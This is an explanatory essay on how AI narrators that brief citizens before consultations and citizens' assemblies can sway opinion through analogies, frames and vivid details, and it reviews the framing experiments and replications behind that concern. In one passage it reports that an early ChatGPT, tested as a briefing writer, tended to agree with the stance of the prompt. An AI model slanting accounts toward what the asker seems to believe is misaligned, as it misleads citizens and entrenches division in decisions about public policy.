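# How AI Narrators' Analogies and Vivid Details Affect Public Consultations

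## What an AI narrator does before a consultation

In a consultation, a public body asks citizens for their views before it makes a decision, such as whether to approve a housing plan, pass a new law or keep parking on a street. Most people who respond are not specialists, so someone has to explain the issue to them first. Officials, experts and facilitators used to do this. In the last few years, public institutions and a few private residents have begun to give part of the work to AI systems, which condense the documents, turn them into a spoken conversation, or answer questions about them. An AI system that does this is an AI narrator, whether it works in text, speech or video.

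Anyone who explains a road scheme, including a human official, has to pick some comparisons and examples and leave out others. But one chatbot may explain the same scheme to thousands of people, and usually nobody checks its answers before they read them. So it matters how much those small choices affect what people remember, believe and argue.

### Where the briefing comes in

In a typical consultation, a public body drafts a proposal and publishes it with an explanation. People read as much as they care to, perhaps ask something at a drop-in event, and send in their answers. Officials sort the answers, and the body decides. The reading stage is often weak. Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Townhall* that online platforms commonly invite people to vote or comment before anyone has helped them understand the plan.

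AI is also starting to be used to sort consultation responses. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from MHCLG, the British ministry for housing and local government, describes a pilot in which AI helps planning teams group and summarise responses. This differs from an AI narrator's job because the AI explains citizens' views to officials. The two jobs can overlap, though. *Towards Effective E-Participation of Citizens in the European Union* (2025) presents AskThePublic, a chatbot that answers from the feedback people have sent to the European Commission's "Have Your Say" platform. A citizen who consults it before writing in hears about the issue from an AI narrator that draws on other citizens' opinions.

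A mini-public puts far more effort into learning. Organisers choose a group of citizens, usually by lot, and give them time to study an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. A large mini-public is called a citizens' assembly. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 1,000 mini-publics worldwide. *Citizens' assemblies*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes three stages. In the learning stage, members hear presentations from experts, stakeholders and advocates and question them. They then deliberate in small groups and plenaries, with independent facilitators, before deciding on their conclusions. By the institute's figures, citizens' assemblies average 85 members and nine meeting days and cost about £758,000, while the smaller citizens' juries average 46 members and five days and cost about £84,000.

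Briefing material is the information citizens receive before or during an assembly, mostly in the learning phase. Critics look for bias there first, so assemblies often have an advisory group, with members from different sides of the issue, that helps shape the material. Involve, a British charity for public participation, includes among its essential criteria for the learning phase balanced, accurate and comprehensive evidence, witnesses with differing views, and enough time to question them.

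The amount of time participants have makes a large difference. Connected by Data's *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* (2026) puts a full citizens' assembly at 30 to 40 hours and a lighter "community assembly" at 4 to 16. The trial lasted one hour, in a village hall, with around 30 members of a Women's Institute. Someone with 40 hours can hear a loaded comparison on the first morning and hear an expert rebut it on the second. In one hour, or in the ten minutes a person might give an online survey, the first account is probably most of what they will hear.

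### The tools, and where each gets its content

The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* distinguishes between using a language model to stand in for an expert, to help facilitate a deliberation, and to produce the briefing material. An AI narrator either stands in for the expert or writes the briefing.

The simplest thing an AI narrator produces before a consultation is a summary of one or more documents. *Building trusting citizen relationships with the help of AI* (Bond, 2025) describes a civic venture of this general kind, the Open Council Network, which uses AI to change how council information reaches residents.

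With one click, Google's NotebookLM turns a user's uploaded sources into an audio overview, a conversation in which two synthetic hosts summarise the material, draw connections between topics and banter. Wang (2024), in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, announced the feature with a warning that these discussions are "not a comprehensive or objective view of a topic" and simply reflect what the user uploaded. The warning is fair but incomplete, because it covers only partiality in the sources. Hosts who draw connections may well introduce a comparison that appears in none of the documents.

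At least one resident has already used NotebookLM to make a podcast about local politics. CommonWealth Beacon's *In Melrose, an experiment in hyper-local AI podcasting* describes how Tom Catalini, who lives in a Boston suburb of about 29,000 people, loaded zoning papers and meeting transcripts into the tool and put the result on Spotify. Two unnamed AI voices, one male and one female, chat about the city's plans for growth for about 15 minutes. Catalini later added a note that the content is entirely AI-generated and that no human has checked the facts. Melrose has lost most of its local reporting, and Catalini called the project "an act of desperation". Many people seem likely to first hear an AI narrator in similar conditions.

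(Incompleteness is not peculiar to machines. When the human facilitators of a French convention on children's time wrote up its fourth session for the members, they too noted that the summary did not aim to be exhaustive, as the document from CESE, the state advisory council that ran the convention, shows.)

Question-and-answer assistants work differently, because nobody knows in advance what they will have to explain. Most civic ones use retrieval-augmented generation. The developers choose a fixed set of documents and convert them into searchable text. When someone asks a question, a search engine finds the passages closest to it in meaning. A language model then uses the question and those passages to write an answer, including any analogy or example.

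Panoramic, a French AI assistant, explains the work of a citizens' convention on the end of life to the public and to parliamentarians. CESE convened the 184 citizens for nine three-day sessions, and they reported in April 2023. Panoramic never briefed them, because CESE's *Convention citoyenne sur la fin de vie* (2024) announced it more than a year later, while parliament was examining a bill on the subject. Weber and Delahaye's *Chancen und Risiken der Künstlichen Intelligenz in der Bürgerbeteiligung*, a slide deck from Make.org, the civic technology company that built the tool, lists its sources as 115 videos (about 40 hours) and 104 pages of PDF. David Mas of Make.org told Democracy Technologies that the search returns something like 30 to 50 results, from which the model writes a short answer. Mas thinks this empowers citizens because nobody edits the answers for them.

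Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who sat on the convention's governance committee, objected in the same interview that Panoramic was mostly repeating the experts. The cameras had filmed the plenaries, where experts spoke, but as far as Landemore could tell, nobody had recorded the small working groups where the citizens argued things out. Mas accepted that this was a gap and explained that working group members usually do not want to be quoted. An assistant can therefore report its sources faithfully and still give a lopsided picture of a citizens' convention, because those sources leave out much of what the citizens said.

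The University of Wuppertal's chatbot, by contrast, is for the members themselves. Blank (2026), in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly*, describes its use in a mini-public on democratic participation in a mid-sized municipality in North Rhine-Westphalia, and calls this the first in Germany to offer members a purpose-built AI system. The researchers filled its database with the information the experts had provided, and members could question it at any time during learning and deliberation. The University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025) gives two reasons for building it. Some people don't dare to ask questions in front of an audience. The way experts present information can also affect members' attitudes as well as their understanding, so a chatbot that answers in simple language might help.

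The first reason is straightforward, but the second is odder, because simple language is also a way of presenting things, and a person or an AI has to choose the words. The researchers know that using AI can also create a risk. *Artificial intelligence and citizens' councils*, the University of Wuppertal's page on the project, lists possibly distorted knowledge from AI among the challenges.

Other trials vary the arrangement. Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* that facilitators in Kirklees, in the north of England, typed in the questions and read the answers aloud. The chatbot in *AI-Voyager* (2026) answers questions about a bill from policy documents, with citations, and lets the user choose the perspective it responds from. The user can therefore at least see which way the account leans.

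Hausladen and colleagues combined several of these elements in a study of a fictional city's plan to give road space to bicycles, trees and benches. One group of participants took a narrated video walk along the redesigned street, while the other got the same content as text and still images. Both groups could then question two assistants: "Flo", which kept to the project documents, and "Gustavo", which encouraged people to reflect on trade-offs. The assistants almost never went beyond the fact package. But people kept asking about costs and the construction schedule, and the assistants had no answers to retrieve because the public body had left both topics out of the real planning documents behind the package.

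### One proposal, told three ways

Take an invented town, Tarnbridge, whose council wants to close the centre to cars. Suppose that every sentence below is true.

> The centre of Tarnbridge is an artery that has slowly furred up. The council proposes to close its six streets to private cars from 10 am to 6 pm in an 18-month trial. The centre would lose 210 parking spaces, and 160 new ones would open eight minutes' walk away.

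> Ruth Amory runs the hardware shop in Bridge Street and sells cement to builders who park at the door. The council proposes to close the centre's six streets to private cars from 10 am to 6 pm in an 18-month trial. The centre would lose 210 parking spaces, and 160 new ones would open eight minutes' walk away.

> On Saturdays children walk to the library past a line of idling cars, with the exhaust at face height. The council proposes to close the centre's six streets to private cars from 10 am to 6 pm in an 18-month trial. The centre would lose 210 parking spaces, and 160 new ones would open eight minutes' walk away.

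Only the opening sentence changes. Each opening sets up a frame, a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. Here, one emphasizes the flow of traffic, another a shopkeeper's trade, and another children's lungs. A frame doesn't need imagery, so calling the trial "a public health measure" would also frame it.

The artery is a metaphorical frame, meaning that it describes one thing as another. It implies things that nobody has stated, such as that the town is ill, that it is getting worse, and that somebody ought to operate. An opponent could use the same metaphor against the plan by saying that the council wants to tie off the town's main artery.

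The account of Ruth Amory's shop is a story, meaning a qualitative description of a single case, whereas a statistic summarises many cases. If a survey showed that four in five shoppers come into Tarnbridge on foot or by bus, the story would still be true but would be a poor guide to the town's trade.

The exhaust at face height is a vivid detail: a concrete, emotive or easily pictured particular that an editor could strike out without changing the main facts. (The categories overlap. The cement is a vivid detail inside a story.)

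None of the three tellings contains false information. A telling would be false if it said the 210 spaces would be removed and not replaced. Anyone with the council's paper could catch that error, but they couldn't use the paper to check the artery analogy in the same way. Retrieving from approved documents and citing a source after every sentence guards against invented facts, and all three tellings would pass that test. Omissions fall between these cases and are harder to judge. If a telling leaves out the 160 new spaces, every remaining sentence is true, yet many readers will come away believing something false.

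Real briefings contain many such choices, most of them innocent. In Hausladen and colleagues' experiment, participants learned that the new paving could hold 1,000 litres of water, or ten bathtubs. Those who watched the narrated video were more likely to repeat comparisons like that one afterwards than those who read the text, but the two groups voted alike. Because both groups received the same content, the experiment tested the effect of the video, not of the comparisons. To measure a comparison's effect, researchers have to give it to one group, withhold it from another, and compare the results.

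### How big is a small effect?

These studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert the gap into an effect size called d. It is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual answers. Suppose people rate the Tarnbridge plan from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. If those who read the artery version average 2.8 points higher than those who read a plain one, then d = 2.8 / 20 = 0.14.

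Even a small shift in opinion could change the result of a close vote. Suppose that opinions follow a normal bell curve with an average of 50, and that everyone above 50 supports the plan, so half the town is in favour. If everyone's opinion rises by d standard deviations, the share of supporters becomes Φ(d), the proportion of a bell curve that lies below d standard deviations above its average. That share is about 56% for d = 0.14 and about 61% for d = 0.28. With a shift of 0.14, a plan that would have lost with 48% support would win with nearly 54%.

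The conversion makes the effect look larger in some ways, because it starts at the peak of the bell curve, where the most people are close to the line between support and opposition. If opinion in Tarnbridge had already split into two hostile camps with hardly anyone between them, the same d would change far fewer votes. It would also change fewer votes if the plan were already popular. In the street experiment, the parts of the redesign won 84% approval on average. A shift of 0.14 from that level would add only about three percentage points, and with groups of 95 and 100 people, random variation could easily hide a gap of that size on any single item.

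## Three views of how much the telling matters

Suppose an AI narrator opens its account of the Tarnbridge plan with the analogy of a furred-up artery. One resident might complain that the council has biased the consultation before anyone has discussed the plan. Another might be unconcerned, since people in Tarnbridge have argued about parking for years and an analogy will hardly change their minds. A third might be pleased that somebody has finally explained the plan in words people will read.

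Each of these reactions has serious defenders among people who study or run public deliberation. Most of them had human organisers in mind, and some wrote long before chatbots existed, so applying their arguments to AI narrators takes an extra step.

### The narrator has power over the outcome

The most worried view rests on four claims:

1. Most people come to a consultation knowing little about the issue.
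2. The first account they meet supplies the categories they then think in.
3. Readers can't see a slant in a text when every sentence in it is accurate.
4. One AI system can give the same slant to everybody.

If all four are true, whoever sets up the narrator can change the result without lying, and can even do it by accident.

The claim about knowledge is probably the least controversial. Warren and Gastil observe in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?* that modern societies are too large and complicated for even the most attentive citizens to engage knowledgeably with most collective decisions. People therefore have to trust others to decide many things for them, and institutions often do little to help them choose whom to trust. Someone who asks a council's chatbot a question similarly has to rely on the answer and has few ways to judge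 it.

The idea that categories confer power goes back to at least 1960, when the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that whoever determines what politics is about runs the country. *Reframing “Framing”*, Friedman's essay for the American public engagement organisation Public Agenda, opens with that passage. One of Friedman's examples is whether Americans see Social Security as a failed system to replace or a successful one that needs normal maintenance.

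Barisione (2012), in *Framing a Deliberation*, applies this to citizens' forums. On this account, a frame first defines the issue, including what is at stake, which options exist and which familiar images go with them. Conclusions about the cause of the problem, who is to blame and what the remedy is then follow with little further argument. In Tarnbridge, the frame presents the centre as having a blockage, which implies that cars cause it, drivers are at fault and the council should clear it. Residents could argue all evening about whether 18 months is too long for a trial without questioning any of this. Barisione concludes that a frame can determine the outcome of a deliberation even when the procedure looks correct, no participant notices the frame and no organiser intended it.

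The main example is Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 deliberative poll. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, bring some of them together to learn about and discuss the issues, and then survey them again. For Tomorrow's Europe, they brought 367 citizens from 27 countries to Brussels for two days. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%, the largest change among dozens of opinion questions.

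Barisione describes the briefing material on pensions as having an "inexorable sacrifice" frame, in which later retirement seems unavoidable. The layout looked fair, with arguments for and against each of four approaches in separate columns. But the opening lines linked longer lives and fewer births to serious consequences for the economy. The two facts in the "Facts" column were about the shrinking share of people of working age and the ageing of the population. Only the last four of the 18 arguments concerned fairness, physically demanding work or the risks to individual pensioners.

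Barisione doesn't claim to know whether the frame caused the 24-point fall. There was no comparison group with a different briefing, and people who learn more about ageing populations may decide for good reasons that later retirement makes sense. Still, the example is a problem for the view that balance means giving both sides equal space, because this briefing gave them equal space but left most of the moral questions to the end.

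Blue and Dale (2016), in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, treat it as common knowledge among practitioners that whoever controls the frame shapes the outcome. Drawing on Calvert and Warren (2014), they explain that a frame determines the scope of the problem, which experts get to speak and which solutions are open for discussion. Blue and Dale were involved in climate panels in Alberta, Canada. One panel, in Edmonton, framed climate change as a matter of energy and cutting emissions, while another framed it as a matter of water and adaptation. Two such panels could hear different experts and make different recommendations even if every expert told the truth.

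Shutaro Aoyama applies the worry directly to AI. Aoyama helped build tools for Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the February 2026 election. One tool let people discuss the party's manifesto with an AI system that explained the current policy, asked what was missing and helped them formulate a revision. In 17 days they sent in 9,688 proposals, and the party adopted 346. In *People Don’t Know What They Want* (2026), Aoyama concludes from this and similar projects that people often have a feeling about an issue without yet having a position on it. If so, a narrator may have more influence than is usually assumed, because a slanted account would help form these people's opinions rather than push existing ones a little to one side.

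Aoyama's company, Plural Reality, makes a tool that questions people individually before a group discussion. An earlier version would end a short exchange by telling users what they meant and drafting a proposal for them. Users loved it, but Aoyama came to call this kind of failure "ventriloquism with good UX" (UX, or user experience, is how pleasant a product is to use). The current version leaves the final wording to the user, and the company designs the rules behind the questions so that outsiders can inspect them. Aoyama doesn't think that is enough: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The emergent effects are the ones nobody planned. They come from the order of the questions, the wording of a summary, or the decision to call one of five concerns the main point, and by Aoyama's account an AI system makes thousands of such choices in a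 session. (Since Aoyama founded the company, this is an admission against interest, which makes it more credible.)

One of Aoyama's success stories may also illustrate the problem. Twenty residents of Ota, a shrinking manufacturing city north of Tokyo, each answered about 15 questions on their phones before meeting to discuss childcare. Aoyama describes a person who at first thinks school lunches should be better. The tool asks whether they would accept a small charge in exchange for better food. By the end, the person would consider sharing the cost if quality really has declined. Aoyama writes that the system did not supply that view. That may be true, but the system did introduce the trade-off, and none of the questions Aoyama quotes is about finding the money elsewhere in the city's budget.

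The remaining claim is about scale, where AI narrators differ most from officials. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* warns that hundreds of millions of people now use AI through the same kind of chatbot, which may narrow what they believe. A rough calculation shows why one shared narrator could be worse than many biased ones. Suppose 100 people each explain the street plan to an equal share of Tarnbridge. Each has a slant that moves listeners by 0.14 standard deviations and is equally likely to favor or oppose the plan. If the slants are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the average shift across the town will typically be about 0.14 / √100 = 0.014 standard deviations. If one AI narrator with a slant of the same size does all the explaining, there are no opposing slants to offset it, and the whole town shifts by 0.14.

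This comparison is too favourable to the humans, who may all have read the same council leaflet. It also assumes that a chatbot leans the same way with everyone. In research described on a University of Bath blog, Anna Mowbray tested an early version of ChatGPT as a writer of briefing material and found that it tended to agree with the stance of the prompt. An assistant like that would push supporters and opponents of the plan further apart, even though the town's average opinion might not change.

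### The influence is real but limited

Other researchers accept that wording can move opinion but doubt that it usually has much effect outside a laboratory. Part of their case is that most early framing experiments gave people a single frame, or none, and compared their opinions. Chong and Druckman argue in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* that this design exaggerates how much framing matters in real politics, where people may hear frames from both sides.

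Even Barisione accepts a version of this. People become more tolerant of a controversial event when it is framed as a free speech issue and less tolerant when it is framed as a public order issue. When people hear both frames, the effects seem to cancel out.

People who change their minds after meeting a new frame are also not always making a mistake. Druckman (2001) reviewed the research and found some isolated cases of incompetence, but concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Suppose a Tarnbridge resident has never wondered where builders load their cement, then reads about Ruth Amory's shop and turns against the closure. They may give the shop's problem too much weight, but they have learned about a real drawback of the plan that they would otherwise have missed.

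Existing opinions and ordinary conversation also limit a narrator's influence. Ruth Amory already knows what parking is worth to her shop, and she will tell her customers. *Deliberation and Framing* extends the point to whole democracies. It argues that citizens can get many of the benefits of deliberation by reasoning about the frames that competing parties offer them.

Perhaps the most useful point on this side is that the people who write briefings have biases too. Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration, drafted the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe, and the organisers consulted members of only four of the eight political groups in the European Parliament. A council deciding whether to use an AI narrator should therefore compare it with the official who would otherwise write the leaflet. The AI could be about as slanted as the official, or less so.

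So the narrator's choices have some effect, on this view, but opposition and conversation will wear most of it away.

That reasoning fits a national election better than a street closure. Perhaps no party will campaign about six streets in Tarnbridge, and a town like Melrose has hardly any local reporters left to supply a rival account. A resident who spends ten minutes on the council's survey after reading one AI summary is in nearly the same position as a volunteer in a one-frame experiment. Chong and Druckman object that real politics is more competitive than those experiments, but the experiments may be a fair model where it isn't.

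Opposing arguments also don't always bring opposing frames. In the pensions briefing, the columns for and against both mostly covered efficiency and public finances. A chatbot told to present both sides might report that supporters want to unblock the town's artery and opponents fear the council will tie it off. That report would include both sides but leave out the children walking to the library. Barisione suggests that organisers first ask how people might think about the topic in different terms. They would then consult parties, unions, academics and civil society groups to map the main frames (sometimes only two or three), and involve people who hold each one in writing the briefing material.

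Readers may also be able to discount a frame once someone points it out. *A Simple Intervention to Reduce Framing Effects* (2016) reports a test in which highlighting the framing in political materials about climate change seemed to reduce its effect on opinion. This partly answers Aoyama. Publishing a system's rules may do little for readers, but marking the frame in the text they are reading could do more.

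### Vivid telling is a democratic gain

People who welcome vivid AI narrators tend to have a different worry, that some citizens never finish the briefing. Chwalisz and colleagues make the fullest case in their July 2026 paper for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. (The web version uses the paper's subtitle as its title, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, where "DelibTech" means deliberative technology.) They point out that information packs are often long and heavy with text, and that people with more time and education are more likely to read them. A dry report therefore favours those people, even if it favours neither side of the argument. AI could turn the same evidence into podcasts, videos or images that more people would follow.

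They also describe a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. Each member received a summary of the day in their own language, produced with an AI tool called Dembrane and reviewed by facilitators. The case is a good example of what people who hold this view hope for, though Jorim Theuns, who co-wrote the paper, is Dembrane's chief executive.

Defenders of vivid telling argue that the council can't simply stick to the plain facts and let people struggle through them, because there is no plain version. According to the FrameWorks Institute's *What's in a Frame?*, every message comes in a frame. Blue and Dale describe an approach to power in which no input into a deliberative forum is neutral. Taking out the people and the comparisons therefore doesn't remove the frame. Barisione did not find the pensions briefing neutral, even though it told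 no individual's story.

Briefings that give only facts might even make the discussion worse. In the University of Bath research, Mowbray found that ChatGPT's briefings on assisted dying were clear and covered a range of ethical and legal considerations, but contained no case studies or personal testimony. Members of citizens' assemblies usually reason partly by telling each other about their own lives, and Mowbray worried that facts alone could make it harder for them to engage with one another.

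If a frame is unavoidable and a dull one shuts people out, organisers ought to present the issue well and be open about how they do it. Public Agenda, as summarised by The Communication Initiative, distinguishes "framing to persuade", which means defining an issue to one's own advantage, from "framing for deliberation", which means clarifying the range of positions so that citizens can better decide what they want. An AI narrator that framed the Tarnbridge plan for deliberation could keep the artery, the hardware shop and the exhaust fumes, but it would have to use all three and tell people whose concern each one expresses. *Deliberative Mini-publics as a Partial Antidote to Authoritarian Information Strategies* proposes that mini-publics answer manipulative frames with accurate information and frames that treat people as free and equal citizens. *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*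 (Barnes, 2026) treats framing as a craft and offers principles for designing questions that turn hostile exchanges into constructive ones.

DemocracyNext supports only some of the things an AI narrator might do. It sees deliberation as a kind of exercise that builds citizens' abilities, and it borrows a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, which is whether an ability remains after the tool is taken away. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still calculate without one, so the abacus is "complementary" to their skill. If the skill fades without the tool, the tool was replacing it and is called "competitive". DemocracyNext therefore approves of AI that turns a dense pack into a podcast or narrows down citizens' own questions for an expert to answer, but objects to AI that weighs competing perspectives for people or hands them ready-made conclusions.

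A summary falls somewhere in between. The paper treats transcription and translation as nearly harmless to citizens' abilities, whereas a first-pass summary does some work that people could have done themselves. It suggests that such a summary may still be worth having if people then question and revise it. The paper acknowledges that many of these tools have never been put to Krakauer's test, so it relies on reasoning to judge whether each one is likely to strengthen or weaken people's abilities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) is more confident that AI can lower the mental effort of taking part without replacing people's judgement. But one of its main examples is a system that suggested politer wording for people's own messages, which is a very different task from explaining a policy to them.

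The case has a weak spot where written material becomes a podcast. DemocracyNext wants human experts to stay involved while organisers decide what evidence to include and write the first drafts, and treats turning the result into a podcast as a separate task. Synthetic hosts like NotebookLM's may add comparisons of their own at that stage, changing more than the format after the experts have finished checking. In discussing tools for self-reflection, DemocracyNext quotes Aoyama's warning about framing effects that transparency doesn't solve. The warning applies at least as well to the podcasts.

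The AI could also ask more and tell less. DemocracyNext likes the idea of an "AI Reflector", which prompts people to work out their own values before they meet. The idea comes from Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), which acknowledges that it still needs a great deal of testing. Revel and Pénigaud also suggest that empowering people arguably means giving them more say over how to frame the question. The example of school lunches in Ota suggests that a system that only asks questions can still frame the issue if it chooses all of them.

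### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Suppose a vivid briefing doubled the number of people who understood the plan and also shifted support by two points in a direction nobody chose. Reasonable people could differ on whether that was a good bargain, and no experiment will settle it for them. The views can also be true of different places, such as a quick online survey and a long assembly. But much of the argument depends on six questions of fact:

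- How strongly does an analogy, or any other frame, change people's judgement? If a single comparison typically does next to nothing, there is much less to fear from an AI narrator's choice of comparisons.
- What lasts in memory? A vivid detail that people forget by the weekend can't do much harm in a consultation that runs for six weeks. It would be more troubling if they remembered Ruth Amory's shop and forgot the survey of how shoppers travel.
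- Do AI systems slant an account when nobody has asked them to, and do they lean the same way each time? The argument about scale needs a consistent slant. Random variation between conversations would mostly cancel out.
- When an AI system does change someone's mind, is it the framing or the facts that did it? If it is mostly the facts, officials can concentrate on checking for errors and omissions and worry less about the imagery.
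- What does discussion do to a frame? People round a table might talk each other out of the artery, or it might be the one phrase they all repeat.
- Does vivid telling help people understand an issue and take part? If listeners merely enjoy the podcast more than the PDF, and then know no more and respond no more often, the main reason for accepting the risk disappears.

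## How much an analogy or frame changes people's judgement

The artery analogy lets Tarnbridge residents apply what they know about arteries to the six streets, though it adds no new information about the streets. Most people know that a blocked artery gets worse without treatment, and roughly what treatment involves. If they reason about the streets in the same way, it can seem to follow that the cars should be cleared out, even though nobody has argued for that.

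Researchers call these carried-over inferences the entailments of a metaphor. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles*, a study of metaphors for vaccines, illustrates them with the habit of talking about arguments as wars. People who think of an argument that way will suppose that the aim is to win it. *The Double Framing Effect of Emotive Metaphors in Argumentation* describes a line of work that treats a metaphor as an argument with unstated premises. Written out, the one about Tarnbridge would run:

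1. The town centre is a blocked artery.
2. A blocked artery needs clearing.
3. So the town centre needs clearing.

Someone who saw the steps might ask whether the centre resembles an artery in the ways that matter.

Experts may make the same mistake. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) cites the economist Paul Krugman's complaint about politicians who wanted to "jump-start" the American economy. The phrase made a short-term measure sound sufficient, because a stalled car needs only one jolt to run by itself. Krugman thought the economy needed years of support.

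This explains how an analogy could change a judgement, but not whether it usually does. The best-known experiments on that are about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first checked what their two comparisons would imply if taken literally. They asked 28 people to imagine either a virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on it. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, with measures like vaccines and hygiene campaigns. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

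In one experiment, 485 students read a paragraph about crime in Addison, a fictional American city. Half read that crime was a beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" its neighbourhoods, and half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. Both versions gave the same figures, which showed crime and murders rising. The students then wrote what Addison should do about crime. Coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, longer sentences) and reform (finding the causes, fixing schools or the economy). Enforcement made up 74% of the answers from students who had read about the beast and 56% from those who had read about the virus.

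In a second experiment, with 253 people online, the two versions differed by one word: "Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or "a virus". The figures were 71% for "beast" and 54% for "virus", a gap of 17 points. Many people had asked for more police, which could mean either arrests or deterrence. Sorting those answers by how each person described a police officer's job widened the gap to 22 points, with 59% for "beast" and 37% for "virus".

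Hearing the word isn't enough to change people's judgement. Another group supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without any metaphor, and the two halves favoured enforcement about equally (64% and 65%). The metaphor's position also seems to matter. When people had to choose one area to investigate before advising the city, 40% of the beast readers picked the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the virus readers. The difference disappeared when the researchers moved the metaphor to the last sentence of the report.

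Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor changes how people read what follows. The report their participants read says that "defense systems" "have weakened", which might make people think of a city wall in one version and an immune system in the other. If they are right, an AI narrator's analogy has more influence when it comes before the facts than after them.

People rarely noticed that the metaphor had influenced them. Only 3% of the students named it as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others named the statistics. In the 2013 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a list of policies to rank instead of asking them to come up with their own. Across 939 participants, 42% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement policy first, against 31% of those who read about a virus. In two of the three experiments, people also had to fill in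 the missing metaphor afterwards, and fewer than half could. Those who had forgotten it chose policies that matched it just as often as those who remembered it. So a council can't ask people whether an analogy swayed them and rely on their answers.

The 2011 paper compares the metaphor's effect with that of political affiliation, which makes the metaphor's effect sound enormous. In two of the experiments, the metaphor shifted answers by 18 to 22 percentage points, while Republicans' answers differed from everyone else's by only 8.

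### The failed replications and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, raised three objections. The first was that the one-word experiment did not depend on one word alone, because phrases like "in good shape" and "regain its strength" run through the whole report and could reinforce either image. The second was that nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so it was impossible to tell whether the beast, the virus or both had influenced people. The third was that nobody had asked participants what they thought beforehand.

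They ran four experiments to fill these gaps, adding a version that called crime just "a problem" and a set of texts without the supporting imagery. The first experiment used a real Dutch city and 253 Dutch participants. The next two had about 250 Americans each, and the last had 1,026. None showed an effect of the metaphor, with or without the supporting imagery. In the largest, an enforcement policy was the first choice of 53% of those who read about a beast, 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read about a problem.

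Something else did move people in the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after. On a scale from 0 to 2, average support for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the American one, whichever version people had read. Those are shifts of roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Reading about a crime wave apparently mattered far more than what anyone called it. (The comparison isn't perfect. The earlier question was about the country's ten largest cities and the later one about the city in the report, and a place where crime is surging may well need different measures.)

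In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), the original researchers blamed the null result on one of the five policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach that both teams had counted as enforcement. In the earlier work, 35 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but in 2014 a new group of 242 rated it 37. The researchers pooled their new data with the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments and counted the policy as reform. With that change, people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement about five percentage points more often than those who read the virus metaphor in each data set.

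That reply is reasonable but not very convincing by itself. The team reclassified the policy after seeing a null result, and the first rating came from only 35 people. Nearly all of the effect in the pooled data came from this one ambiguous policy, which 32% of the virus readers and 20% of the beast readers chose. For welfare and jobs, which people rated as the clearest reform, the difference was the opposite of what the theory predicts. 24% of the beast readers chose it, compared with 18% of the virus readers, though that could easily be chance.

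A new experiment in the same paper is better evidence. It left out the disputed policy and had 521 people choose between street patrols and education. Of those who had read the beast metaphor, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who had read the virus metaphor, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Political party made a much bigger difference this time, with 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats choosing patrols, which contradicts the same researchers' earlier claim that the metaphor matters more than party.

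The table shows the main results on one scale. The values of d are approximate and come from treating each choice as a cutoff on a bell curve, as in the Tarnbridge calculation.

| Experiment | What readers did | People | Chose enforcement: beast / virus | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, first | Wrote their own proposals | 485 | 74% / 56% | 0.49 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, second | Wrote their own proposals | 253 | 71% / 54% | 0.45 |
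| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, three combined | Ranked four or five policies | 939 | 42% / 31% | 0.29 |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014, largest | Ranked five policies | 697 (beast and virus only) | 53% / 55% | −0.06 |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, two options | Chose between two policies | 521 | 61% / 53% | 0.19 |

An analogy or frame seems to affect people's judgement less when they choose from a list than when they have to come up with a solution. Consultations use both kinds of question, so an analogy may change residents' written comments more than the boxes they tick. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the experiments also differed in date and participants.

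A single metaphor can probably shift people's choices by a few points when it comes early and the options clearly match it. Steen and colleagues' null result doesn't rule that out, because their largest experiment had about 350 people reading each metaphor. That was enough to reliably detect a difference of around d = 0.2, but it could easily have missed one half that size.

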